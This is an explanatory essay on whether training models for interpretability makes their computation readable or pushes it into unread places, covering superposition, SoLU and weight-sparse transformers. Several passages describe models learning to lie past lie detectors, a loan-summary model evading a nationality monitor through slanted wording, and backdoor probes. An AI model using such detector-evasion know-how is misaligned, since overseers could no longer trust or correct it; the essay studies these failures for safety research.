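# Does training for interpretability change what a model is willing to hide?

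## What does it mean to train for interpretability, and what counts as hiding?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Most researchers in the field examine models after training, but some change the training so that the finished model is easier to read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach post-hoc interpretability and the second intrinsic interpretability. For a method to count as intrinsic, the model's readable parts must lie on the causal path from input to output, so that altering them alters what the model does. Developers can also feed a post-hoc tool's readings back into training. Interpretability training means any change to architecture, loss or reward that aims to make a model's internals easier to read, or that uses a reading of them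 as a training signal.

Training for interpretability may make a model's whole computation readable. It may also leave an unreadable part that the tools do not cover, or teach the model to lie in ways that a detector misses. People call both failures "hiding", but they have different causes and it would take different experiments to reveal them.

### What there is to read inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit influences another. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change when the input changes, while the weights stay the same. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on Python code and found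 a neuron that is active on an opening quotation mark, single or double, which they called a "quote detector".

Large language models are transformers, which stack layers of two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each position. Every block takes its input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that vector. After any layer, the stream therefore equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the blocks have added so far. In the Python model, the first MLP adds information about the quotation mark to the stream, and an attention block in layer 10 reads it from there.

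A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers. In the standard example, which uses word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", which suggests that a direction represents gender.

Features often don't have their own neurons, which makes them harder to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It describes a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are neurons, by using overlapping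 directions, is called superposition. One active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this interference matters little if features rarely occur together. Superposition could let a network represent many more features, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

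Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. These neurons respond to several unrelated features. One might be active on both quotation marks and the names of rivers, for example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need. Structural penalties are mainly meant to remove polysemantic neurons, whatever their origin.

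A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. The Python model's circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. To check that a circuit does what they think, researchers ablate components, meaning they remove them or fix their outputs at a constant, and see what depends on them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fixed every component outside their circuits at its average value, and the model still did the tasks. When they ablated only the circuits, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary, which is rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, and redundant pathways are one reason the two conditions are hard to meet together.

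The last tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In one example from the same survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. They built a probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for the probe to pick up.

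### The objective and its price

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Many kinds of interpretability training add a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × legibility penalty

The penalty is a number meant to fall as the network becomes easier to read. It is a regulariser, a term that favours some solutions over others. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. At λ = 0 training is ordinary, and at very large λ the network with the lowest total loss satisfies the penalty but does the task badly.

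*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a clear case of training for interpretability. The method gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection by its length times the absolute size of its weight, so long, strong connections are penalized most. Without the length term, this is a familiar sparsity penalty, the sum of absolute weights. Performance mostly suffered little. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent on handwritten digits and stayed at 100 percent on addition modulo 59, though the error on one symbolic formula rose about elevenfold, from a very small base.

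Some methods impose a hard limit and need no λ. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Like λ, the limit controls the trade-off between simplicity and performance. Tightening it made circuits simpler but predictions worse, while a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had simpler circuits and better predictions.

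Nobody has a formula for whether a person can follow a computation, so such schemes use connection length and circuit size as stand-ins, because a computer can calculate them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this about circuit size, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that they could understand them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, lowers whatever quantity the formula contains in any way that does little harm to performance on the task. It can do this by making the computation simpler, or by leaving it just as tangled but putting it where the formula does not count it.

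Language models usually go through a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a reference model's output distribution. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

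average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The best possible π has a simple form: it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the total is one. A made-up case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 99 times in 100 and otherwise tells a lie that goes undetected, and suppose the truth earns 1 and the lie earns 2. With β = 1 the best policy lies just under 3 percent of the time. With β = 0.1 it lies more than 99 percent of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a weak KL penalty clearly leaves room for a small difference in reward to turn an honest model into a dishonest one.

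### Constraints on structure and signals from a reader

Interpretability training comes in two families. One constrains the structure of the network. Sparsity penalties and limits reduce the number of active weights or neurons. Modularity penalties push a network to split into parts with few links between them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a penalty that multiplies two standard measures of weight size. In small networks that learned to copy their input, this penalty produced separate modules, but neither measure did so alone. Locality penalties, such as the one on connection length, keep neurons that communicate close together. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that such a network, unlike a brain, is not physically held to its layout, and that the evidence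 for brain-inspired training comes only from small tasks. Designers sometimes deliberately let information bypass the readable part of a model. The survey by Gao and colleagues includes hybrid models with a side channel for this purpose, because performance suffers without it.

The other family puts a tool that reads the model into the training signal. Probes were not invented for this. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, they began as a diagnostic for frozen models and have since become safety monitors. A developer can bring a probe into training at a distance, by letting it influence the labels on the training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, did this with a probe for lies. Or the developer can put the probe's score straight into the reward. Bhalla and colleagues give the general form:

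new reward = old reward − λ × score

Here the score estimates how strongly a response expresses some unwanted trait, such as flattery. Including it in the formula for the best policy gives each response's probability an extra factor of exp(−λ × score/β). The pressure from the probe therefore depends on the ratio of λ to β, so a strong KL penalty also weakens the probe's effect. Because the factor depends only on the score, a flattering response that happens to score low is not penalized.

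### Two meanings of hiding

Displacement is computation moving to a place or format that the interpretability measure does not cover. It requires no intent, only a measure with gaps and an optimiser that lowers the measure, so a structural penalty can cause displacement in a model that has no tendency to deceive. For example, a penalty on the wiring of a network that adds numbers modulo 59 could push part of the sum into a form that the penalty counts less. Something close to this happened with softmax linear units, an activation function meant to give each neuron one clear meaning, where features survived in faint activations that a later operation amplified. Barez and colleagues describe this as "smuggling" and are right to use the quotation marks, because the displacement was not deliberate.

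To show displacement, a researcher has to look outside the part of the network that the measure covers. One way is to ablate everything outside that part and see whether performance on the task drops. If it does, the network was relying at least partly on what was ablated. The researcher also has to compare the network with one of the same design trained without the penalty, because the unreadable remainder may have been present before the penalty was applied. If performance doesn't drop, the evidence is weaker, because another component may have compensated for the ablated one.

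Strategic concealment is deceptive behaviour that a model learns because training rewards undetected deception. The evidence for it comes from the model's behaviour and incentives, and it can occur without any change in how readable the model's internals are. An experiment needs a clear standard of deception, a detector that sometimes misses, and a higher reward for an undetected lie than for the truth. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. In their set-up, an undetected lie earns 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. A model's willingness to hide can then be measured as the share of its responses that are deceptive after training with rewards like these. To test whether the incentive caused the result, researchers can repeat the training with a better detector and change nothing else. A held-out detector,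 which is not used in training, can help show whether the remaining lies merely evade the original one.

The payoffs also provide a rough way to interpret a high deception rate. Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of deceptive responses it catches. A lie told without regard to the detector earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which beats the truth only when t is below one third. A lie that fits a gap in the detector earns 2 whatever t is. So if a model lies often despite a detector that catches most lies, it has probably learned which lies get through, and its deception rate reflects skill at evasion as well as any general tendency to lie.

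None of this settles whether the model has anything like a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception more narrowly, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to bring about some outcome. It distinguishes this from passive deception, like a stick insect's camouflage, and conditioned deception, like an opossum playing dead. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably an example of conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player would act differently if they believed something different about their opponent. We can therefore distinguish conditioned from strategic deception by changing what the model has reason to think the other party believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

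Their hardest example is a model from Farquhar and colleagues (2025) that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a reflex because the task was so narrow, but say they would need to investigate further to know. If slanted summaries count as deceptive, this is strategic concealment whether or not it is a reflex, because training rewarded what the monitor missed.

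## Why can making some neurons readable make other features harder to read?

A network can often lower a legibility penalty without changing what it computes. For example, a neuron with the ReLU activation function passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If its activation on some input is 4 and its outgoing weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the next layer. Dividing the neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten changes the activation to 0.4 and the outgoing weight to 5, so the contribution is still 2. The contribution stays the same on every other input too, because dividing a ReLU's input by ten also divides its output by ten. But the neuron now adds only a tenth as much to an L1 penalty on activations, which is the sum of their absolute values.

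This loophole is well known from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to convert a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and back. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that shrinking the numbers in the list and enlarging the weights that convert them back can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or the count of nonzero numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) extends the argument to any smooth penalty that is lowest at zero, and concludes that the loophole defeats the purpose of a sparsity penalty.

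The usual remedy is to limit the weights as well. If the neuron above has a single incoming weight of 1, and the penalty also includes the squares of its two weights, the original version has a total penalty of 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. The version with the tenfold smaller activation has a penalty of 0.4 + 0.01 + 25 = 25.41. The penalty is lowest, at about 3.2, when the activation is about 1.9, so a little rescaling still reduces the penalty but too much increases it. Researchers can also fix the length of each feature's outgoing weight vector at one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) examines the two remedies together and notes that the weight penalty affects only the incoming weights once those lengths are fixed.

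Even with the loophole closed, an L1 penalty depends on how large activations are, while researchers care about how many are nonzero. In an example from the paper on gated autoencoders, a single feature has a true value of 1 and the penalty has a strength of 1. The loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Outputting the true value would give no error but a penalty of 1. A hard limit on the number of nonzero activations avoids this problem, but according to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, such limits make the loss jump abruptly, which can slow training.

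Rescaling alone leaves a neuron just as readable. A quote detector that peaks at 0.4 is as clear as one that peaks at 4. Readability suffers when the task also rewards features that are hard to read, because the model can then encode them in small activations with little penalty.

### Why training favours shared neurons

Suppose a layer has only one dimension to represent two features. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network represents the first feature and ignores the second, the average squared error is p/3. The network could instead store the first value minus the second. ReLU then recovers the first feature from the positive part and the second from the negative part, with errors only when both are present and partly cancel. This reduces the average squared error to p²/3. If each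 feature is present a tenth of the time, the average squared error is 0.033 when the network ignores one feature and 0.0033 when the two share the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature case for *Toy Models of Superposition*, varying how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. They found sharp transitions between ignoring the second feature, storing both in superposition and giving the second feature the whole dimension. In the formula they derived, representing a feature reduces error and overlap with other features increases it. In a purely linear network, the increase always outweighs the reduction once the dimensions run out. With ReLU, interference that pushes an absent feature below zero adds no error, because ReLU turns it back into zero.

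How readable such a pair of features is depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variation in each. This is one way a simple probe can miss information that the network uses.

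With many features, the network has to divide its dimensions among them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and the sum runs over all features. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of the pair above has a capacity of one half, and each of the five features in the earlier pentagon has two fifths. At the lowest loss, the most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, a feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above some threshold T and is dropped if its importance is below 2T/(k − 1). Here k is the kurtosis,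 a statistic that grows as a feature becomes rarer. At k = 21, features share dimensions if their importance lies between a tenth of T and T. At k = 3 or below, no features share.

Language is full of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of several members of their team, though those names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a toy model in which a network without superposition represents only the most frequent features. With superposition, the loss in this model falls quickly and predictably as the network grows. This is only evidence from a toy model, but it suggests that developers would lose a good deal of performance by giving up superposition.

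A penalty that really removes superposition therefore tends to remove features. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by putting an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, and the loss went up. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron. In the basic toy models, the same weights encode and decode a feature, so the rescaling trick isn't available, which may be one reason the penalty works so well there. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required alterations 80 percent as large as the input.

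The conflict could be milder in practice for two reasons. First, polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. If only one of these features is active, with a value of 1, the two activations are 0.71 each and the L1 penalty is 1.41. Rotating the features to line up with the neurons lowers the penalty to 1 and loses no information, so here an L1 penalty makes the network more readable. Second, superposition saves neurons, but developers pay for computation. Elhage and colleagues suggest that in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few blocks of its neurons on each input, extra neurons add so little computation that superposition might no longer be worth its interference. They did not build such a model.

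Ordinary networks can combine superposition with rescaling. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute absolute values and found neurons that stored two features at different sizes. In an idealised version, the incoming weights are 2 and −½ and the outgoing weights are ½ and 2, so the larger outgoing weight restores the fainter feature's full effect. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would see the first feature and conclude that the neuron represented nothing else.

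### Softmax linear units

Before the toy models, many of the same researchers had tried to discourage polysemantic neurons in real language models by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from GeLU, a common choice in transformers, which multiplies each input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x alone: approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). They replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

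SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. A large input to one neuron therefore suppresses the others in its layer. For an input of (4, 0, 0, 0), the softmax gives the first neuron about 95 percent of the total, so its activation is about 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron gets a quarter of the total, so its activation falls to 0.25. This preserves a feature that lines up with one neuron but weakens a feature spread over many.

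In this form SoLU seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models generally performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then removed almost all of this loss by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function, an operation that rescales a vector of activations to a standard size. Across models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, SoLU with LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1 percent. Results on individual tests were mixed, with arithmetic apparently better and trivia questions worse.

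To measure readability, the researchers compared SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers to ordinary models of the same sizes, drawing 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, one of the researchers looked at about 20 passages of text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from, and had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. Among models with up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. With 240 neurons from each type of model, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

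In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons in 60 that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain had shrunk. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in deep networks. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its neurons scored about halfway between the other two. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the LayerNorm, which they had added to restore performance.

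Some of the neurons the team found do look convincing. One, in a one-layer model, was active on text in base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. With only one layer, researchers can calculate directly which next tokens a neuron makes more likely. This neuron made random-looking mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, as a base64 detector should. Elsewhere, three early neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and one responded to numbers only when they counted people. The gain was most noticeable in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress.

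### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Ignoring any adjustments the network learns, a vector with four entries then has a length of 2 (the square root of four), however small it was before, unless its entries are all equal. The paper's example of (1, 1, 1, 1) would become all zeros, so a pattern with alternating signs shows the effect better.

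| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

The first input stands for a feature with its own neuron, and the second for a feature spread over all four. After SoLU, the first peaks at about 3.8 and the second at only 0.44. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2 and restores the second's original values. When the third input, the sum of the first two, goes through the same steps, the spread-out feature almost vanishes from the output because the strong neuron dominates both the softmax and the rescaling.

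These numbers match what Elhage and colleagues suspected, that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features that line up with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active. This can work if features are rare, because a lower-tier feature will then often be active on its own.

SoLU divides every entry of x · exp(x) by the same positive number, the sum of exponentials. LayerNorm gives the same output when all its inputs are scaled by the same positive number, so it cancels this division, and a network that used x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would produce identical outputs. The division makes spread-out features look faint in the activations that researchers inspect, but has no effect on what the rest of the network receives. This is the same as the earlier rescaling argument, except that the scale changes with each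 input. The exponential still affects the computation because it favours large entries over small ones within the same vector, so SoLU may still push some features towards single neurons.

To look for the lower tier, Elhage and colleagues collected passages that activated neurons weakly as well as strongly, and compared the activations before and after LayerNorm. The team had a strong impression that, for neurons that had seemed readable, many more passages failed to fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially at low activations. One of them then sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. At low activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before. The sorting was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the effect was striking enough that the team believed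 it was real.

LayerNorm may also have helped for more ordinary reasons. Elhage and colleagues had added it because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and they later attributed only "at least part" of the improvement to superposition. Multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed constant instead of applying LayerNorm would separate the two explanations, because it would correct the overall scale without boosting faint vectors relative to strong ones. If performance stayed low, the boost would be what mattered. Setting the small activations to zero before LayerNorm and measuring how much the loss rises would test more directly for displacement.

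Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could bring them back. Elhage and colleagues considered this the first real evidence for superposition over rival explanations of polysemantic neurons, though they called it circumstantial. They also suspected that the remaining features were harder to study than in an ordinary model, and warned that someone who looked only at SoLU's activations might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

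They nevertheless judged SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many more features than before. In the abstract on the website of Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, they call it "a net win" but concede that there is "no free lunch". That verdict is reasonable if the aim is to learn what kinds of features language models contain, but much less reassuring if the aim is to show that a model contains no harmful feature, since a search for one would have to cover the faint activations too.

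### Later readings of the result

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has a single meaning when strongly active. The team had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron was clean in general, but further experiments made that seem less likely, at least once researchers optimise for clean strong activations. SoLU made spread-out features faint, and the test ignored faint activations, so it could miss those features. One of the three evaluators was less willing to overlook small activations and rated only about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons readable, against about 40 percent for the other two. All three rated about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons readable. This hints that SoLU's benefit is larger under a stricter standard, but the team hesitated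 to draw much from it, and the evaluators saw the activations from before LayerNorm, where the faint features are faintest.

Other measures of readability have similar gaps. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it. The blinded test of SoLU included no ablations or other interventions, so it supports only a modest claim about most of the neurons that passed.

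One outside experiment suggests that SoLU also changes how much information a layer passes on. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one three- or four-layer model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between them. Feeding a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model's later layers increased the loss more than the reverse did, at every layer they tried. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. The result probably doesn't mean that SoLU models are harder to join, because two identical SoLU models joined more easily than two identical GeLU models. The models were joined at the residual stream, downstream of the neurons, so the experiment can't show whether features were hidden in faint activations. But it suggests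 that models with similar test scores can differ in what they represent, and that SoLU may have lost some features as well as displacing others. The largest model had 13 million parameters, so the result may not hold at the scale of the original experiments.

SoLU is an early example of a wider problem with designs meant to be readable. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a layer in which every unit combines two inputs by a visible logical rule, either "A and B" or "A and not B". The design ensures that the rule is readable, and a small subset of the inputs is readable too. But in general A and B are polysemantic directions, so a person can see how the layer combines them without knowing what they mean. The unreadable part of this layer is in the units' inputs, whereas in SoLU it was in activations too small to attract attention.

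According to Barez and colleagues, SoLU's main limitation is that it displaces superposition through LayerNorm. They argue that a local constraint may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through weight sparsity. SoLU fits their argument because it acted at one point in each layer, and the next operation could undo it. A constraint on every weight matrix leaves fewer places for displaced features to go, but rare features remain just as useful for predicting text.

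## Do weight-sparse transformers leave anything outside their readable circuits?

A limit on the number of nonzero weights also closes the rescaling loophole, because a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers under this limit and extracted small circuits that people could follow. The paper's appendices and several later tests suggest that these circuits omit part of what the models do and sometimes misrepresent it.

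### Training and pruning a sparse model

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. Their training data is Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Training starts with every weight free to be nonzero. After each update, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily, or anneals, over the first half of training, until it reaches about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so they can return if they become larger than the weights currently kept. A milder rule leaves at most a quarter of the activations nonzero at various points in each layer.

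One component, a dense table, is exempt from the sparsity limit. It adjusts the probability of each possible next token based only on the most recent token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to read because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. It can't help with a task in which the correct answer depends on something earlier in the program.

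The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the matching quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers pruned the model without changing its weights. They treated individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel as nodes, and gave each node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off switch directly, so the method gives each switch an adjustable number, turns the node on when that number is positive, and uses a smooth approximation of the switch to compute gradients. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for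 every node left on. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. Because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, they also refitted the scale and offset of the final outputs, but said it was unclear whether this was principled.

### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit, with its 12 nodes and 9 edges (nonzero weights that connect two nodes), works in two steps.

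First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer read the opening quotation mark. One detects quotes, and the other classifies the mark by being positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to its own residual channel.

The second step happens in an attention head in layer 10. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies an average of the values at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies the classifier's output from there. A positive output makes a double quote more likely, and a negative output makes a single quote more likely.

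Forty-one edges connect the two neurons, the key channel and the value channel to the rest of the network. This circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably matter for something else. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes respond to across all the training data and found that only some have exactly one meaning. The circuit therefore fully explains how the model closes these strings, but not everything its parts do.

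### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar training loss, whatever level of task performance the researchers required.

The bracket-counting circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, provides stronger evidence than the ablation tests of sufficiency and necessity. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did fail on long lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. The long-list attack also worked on unpruned dense models of similar ability.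 A circuit that was merely an artefact of pruning would be unlikely to predict these failures.

The 16-fold figure depends on the comparison, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how an ordinary dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results on tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations instead of the outputs of the MLP layer. These counts can't be compared with OpenAI's because they cover only one type of node and a different task. But they show that a dense model's circuits can look far more complicated than they are if researchers choose the wrong units. Gao and colleagues used the same units and pruning method for both kinds of model, so their comparison is at least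 fair.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are much faster at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. The H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and only about 60 trillion on everything else. The team expects that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, and has not yet kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One of the researchers calls having to pretrain an interpretable model a "downside of our approach" in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

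"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" also describes an attempt to explain dense models using sparse ones. The method trains a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. In one test, changing the sparse model's quote classifier from double to single and applying the translated change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that some readable features have counterparts in the dense model, but the method can't reveal dense-model computations that the sparse model never learned to copy.

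### Information in magnitudes

A circuit diagram is easiest to understand if every node is either on or off. To test how close their circuits came to this, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold, and measured how much the task loss rose.

Circuits could often still work after being binarised. For a given total model size, allowing fewer nonzero weights tended to give smaller circuits that were harder to binarise, though the results were very noisy. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant generally helped.

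Such a trade-off would be expected because ten on/off nodes can represent 1,024 different states, while three can represent only eight. If a task needs more than eight states and the circuit has only three nodes, some of them have to take intermediate values. OpenAI's main measure of interpretability, the number of edges, doesn't capture the information in those values. The result is therefore consistent with displacement, in which information moves from the wiring into the magnitudes of the nodes' values. But the result is noisy, so it only suggests displacement, and no one seems to have measured how much information the magnitudes carry.

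Values between on and off can also be understandable. In the bracket-counting model, one node takes three values, which mark whether the current position is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. A person can follow both, but has to explain what each level means as well as when the node is active.

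Weight-sparse transformers still have some superposition. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often spread across several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models might be too narrow to give each concept its own node, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Or a small amount of superposition among a few nodes might always be advantageous, in which case more width wouldn't remove it.

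### A redundant write and what rescaling can hide

The simple account of bracket counting was also partly simplified by hand. It includes 6 channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges.

The layer 3 channels matter because they write to residual channel 1249, which carries the bracket signal. Layer 2 also writes to this channel, and the two layers' contributions were highly correlated, so the researchers suspected that layer 3 was only amplifying layer 2. On the training data, setting layer 3's write to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's write raised the loss by only 0.0007. The researchers concluded that layer 3's write was redundant, removed layer 3 from the circuit and enlarged layer 2's write to compensate.

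They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. Suppose, as an invented example, that layer 3 amplified the bracket signal but also used the same channel to mark dictionaries. On a test set that contained only lists, a larger write from layer 2 would fully replace layer 3, so the circuit would pass even though its description left out the dictionary signal. The replacement test used the full range of training data to avoid this problem.

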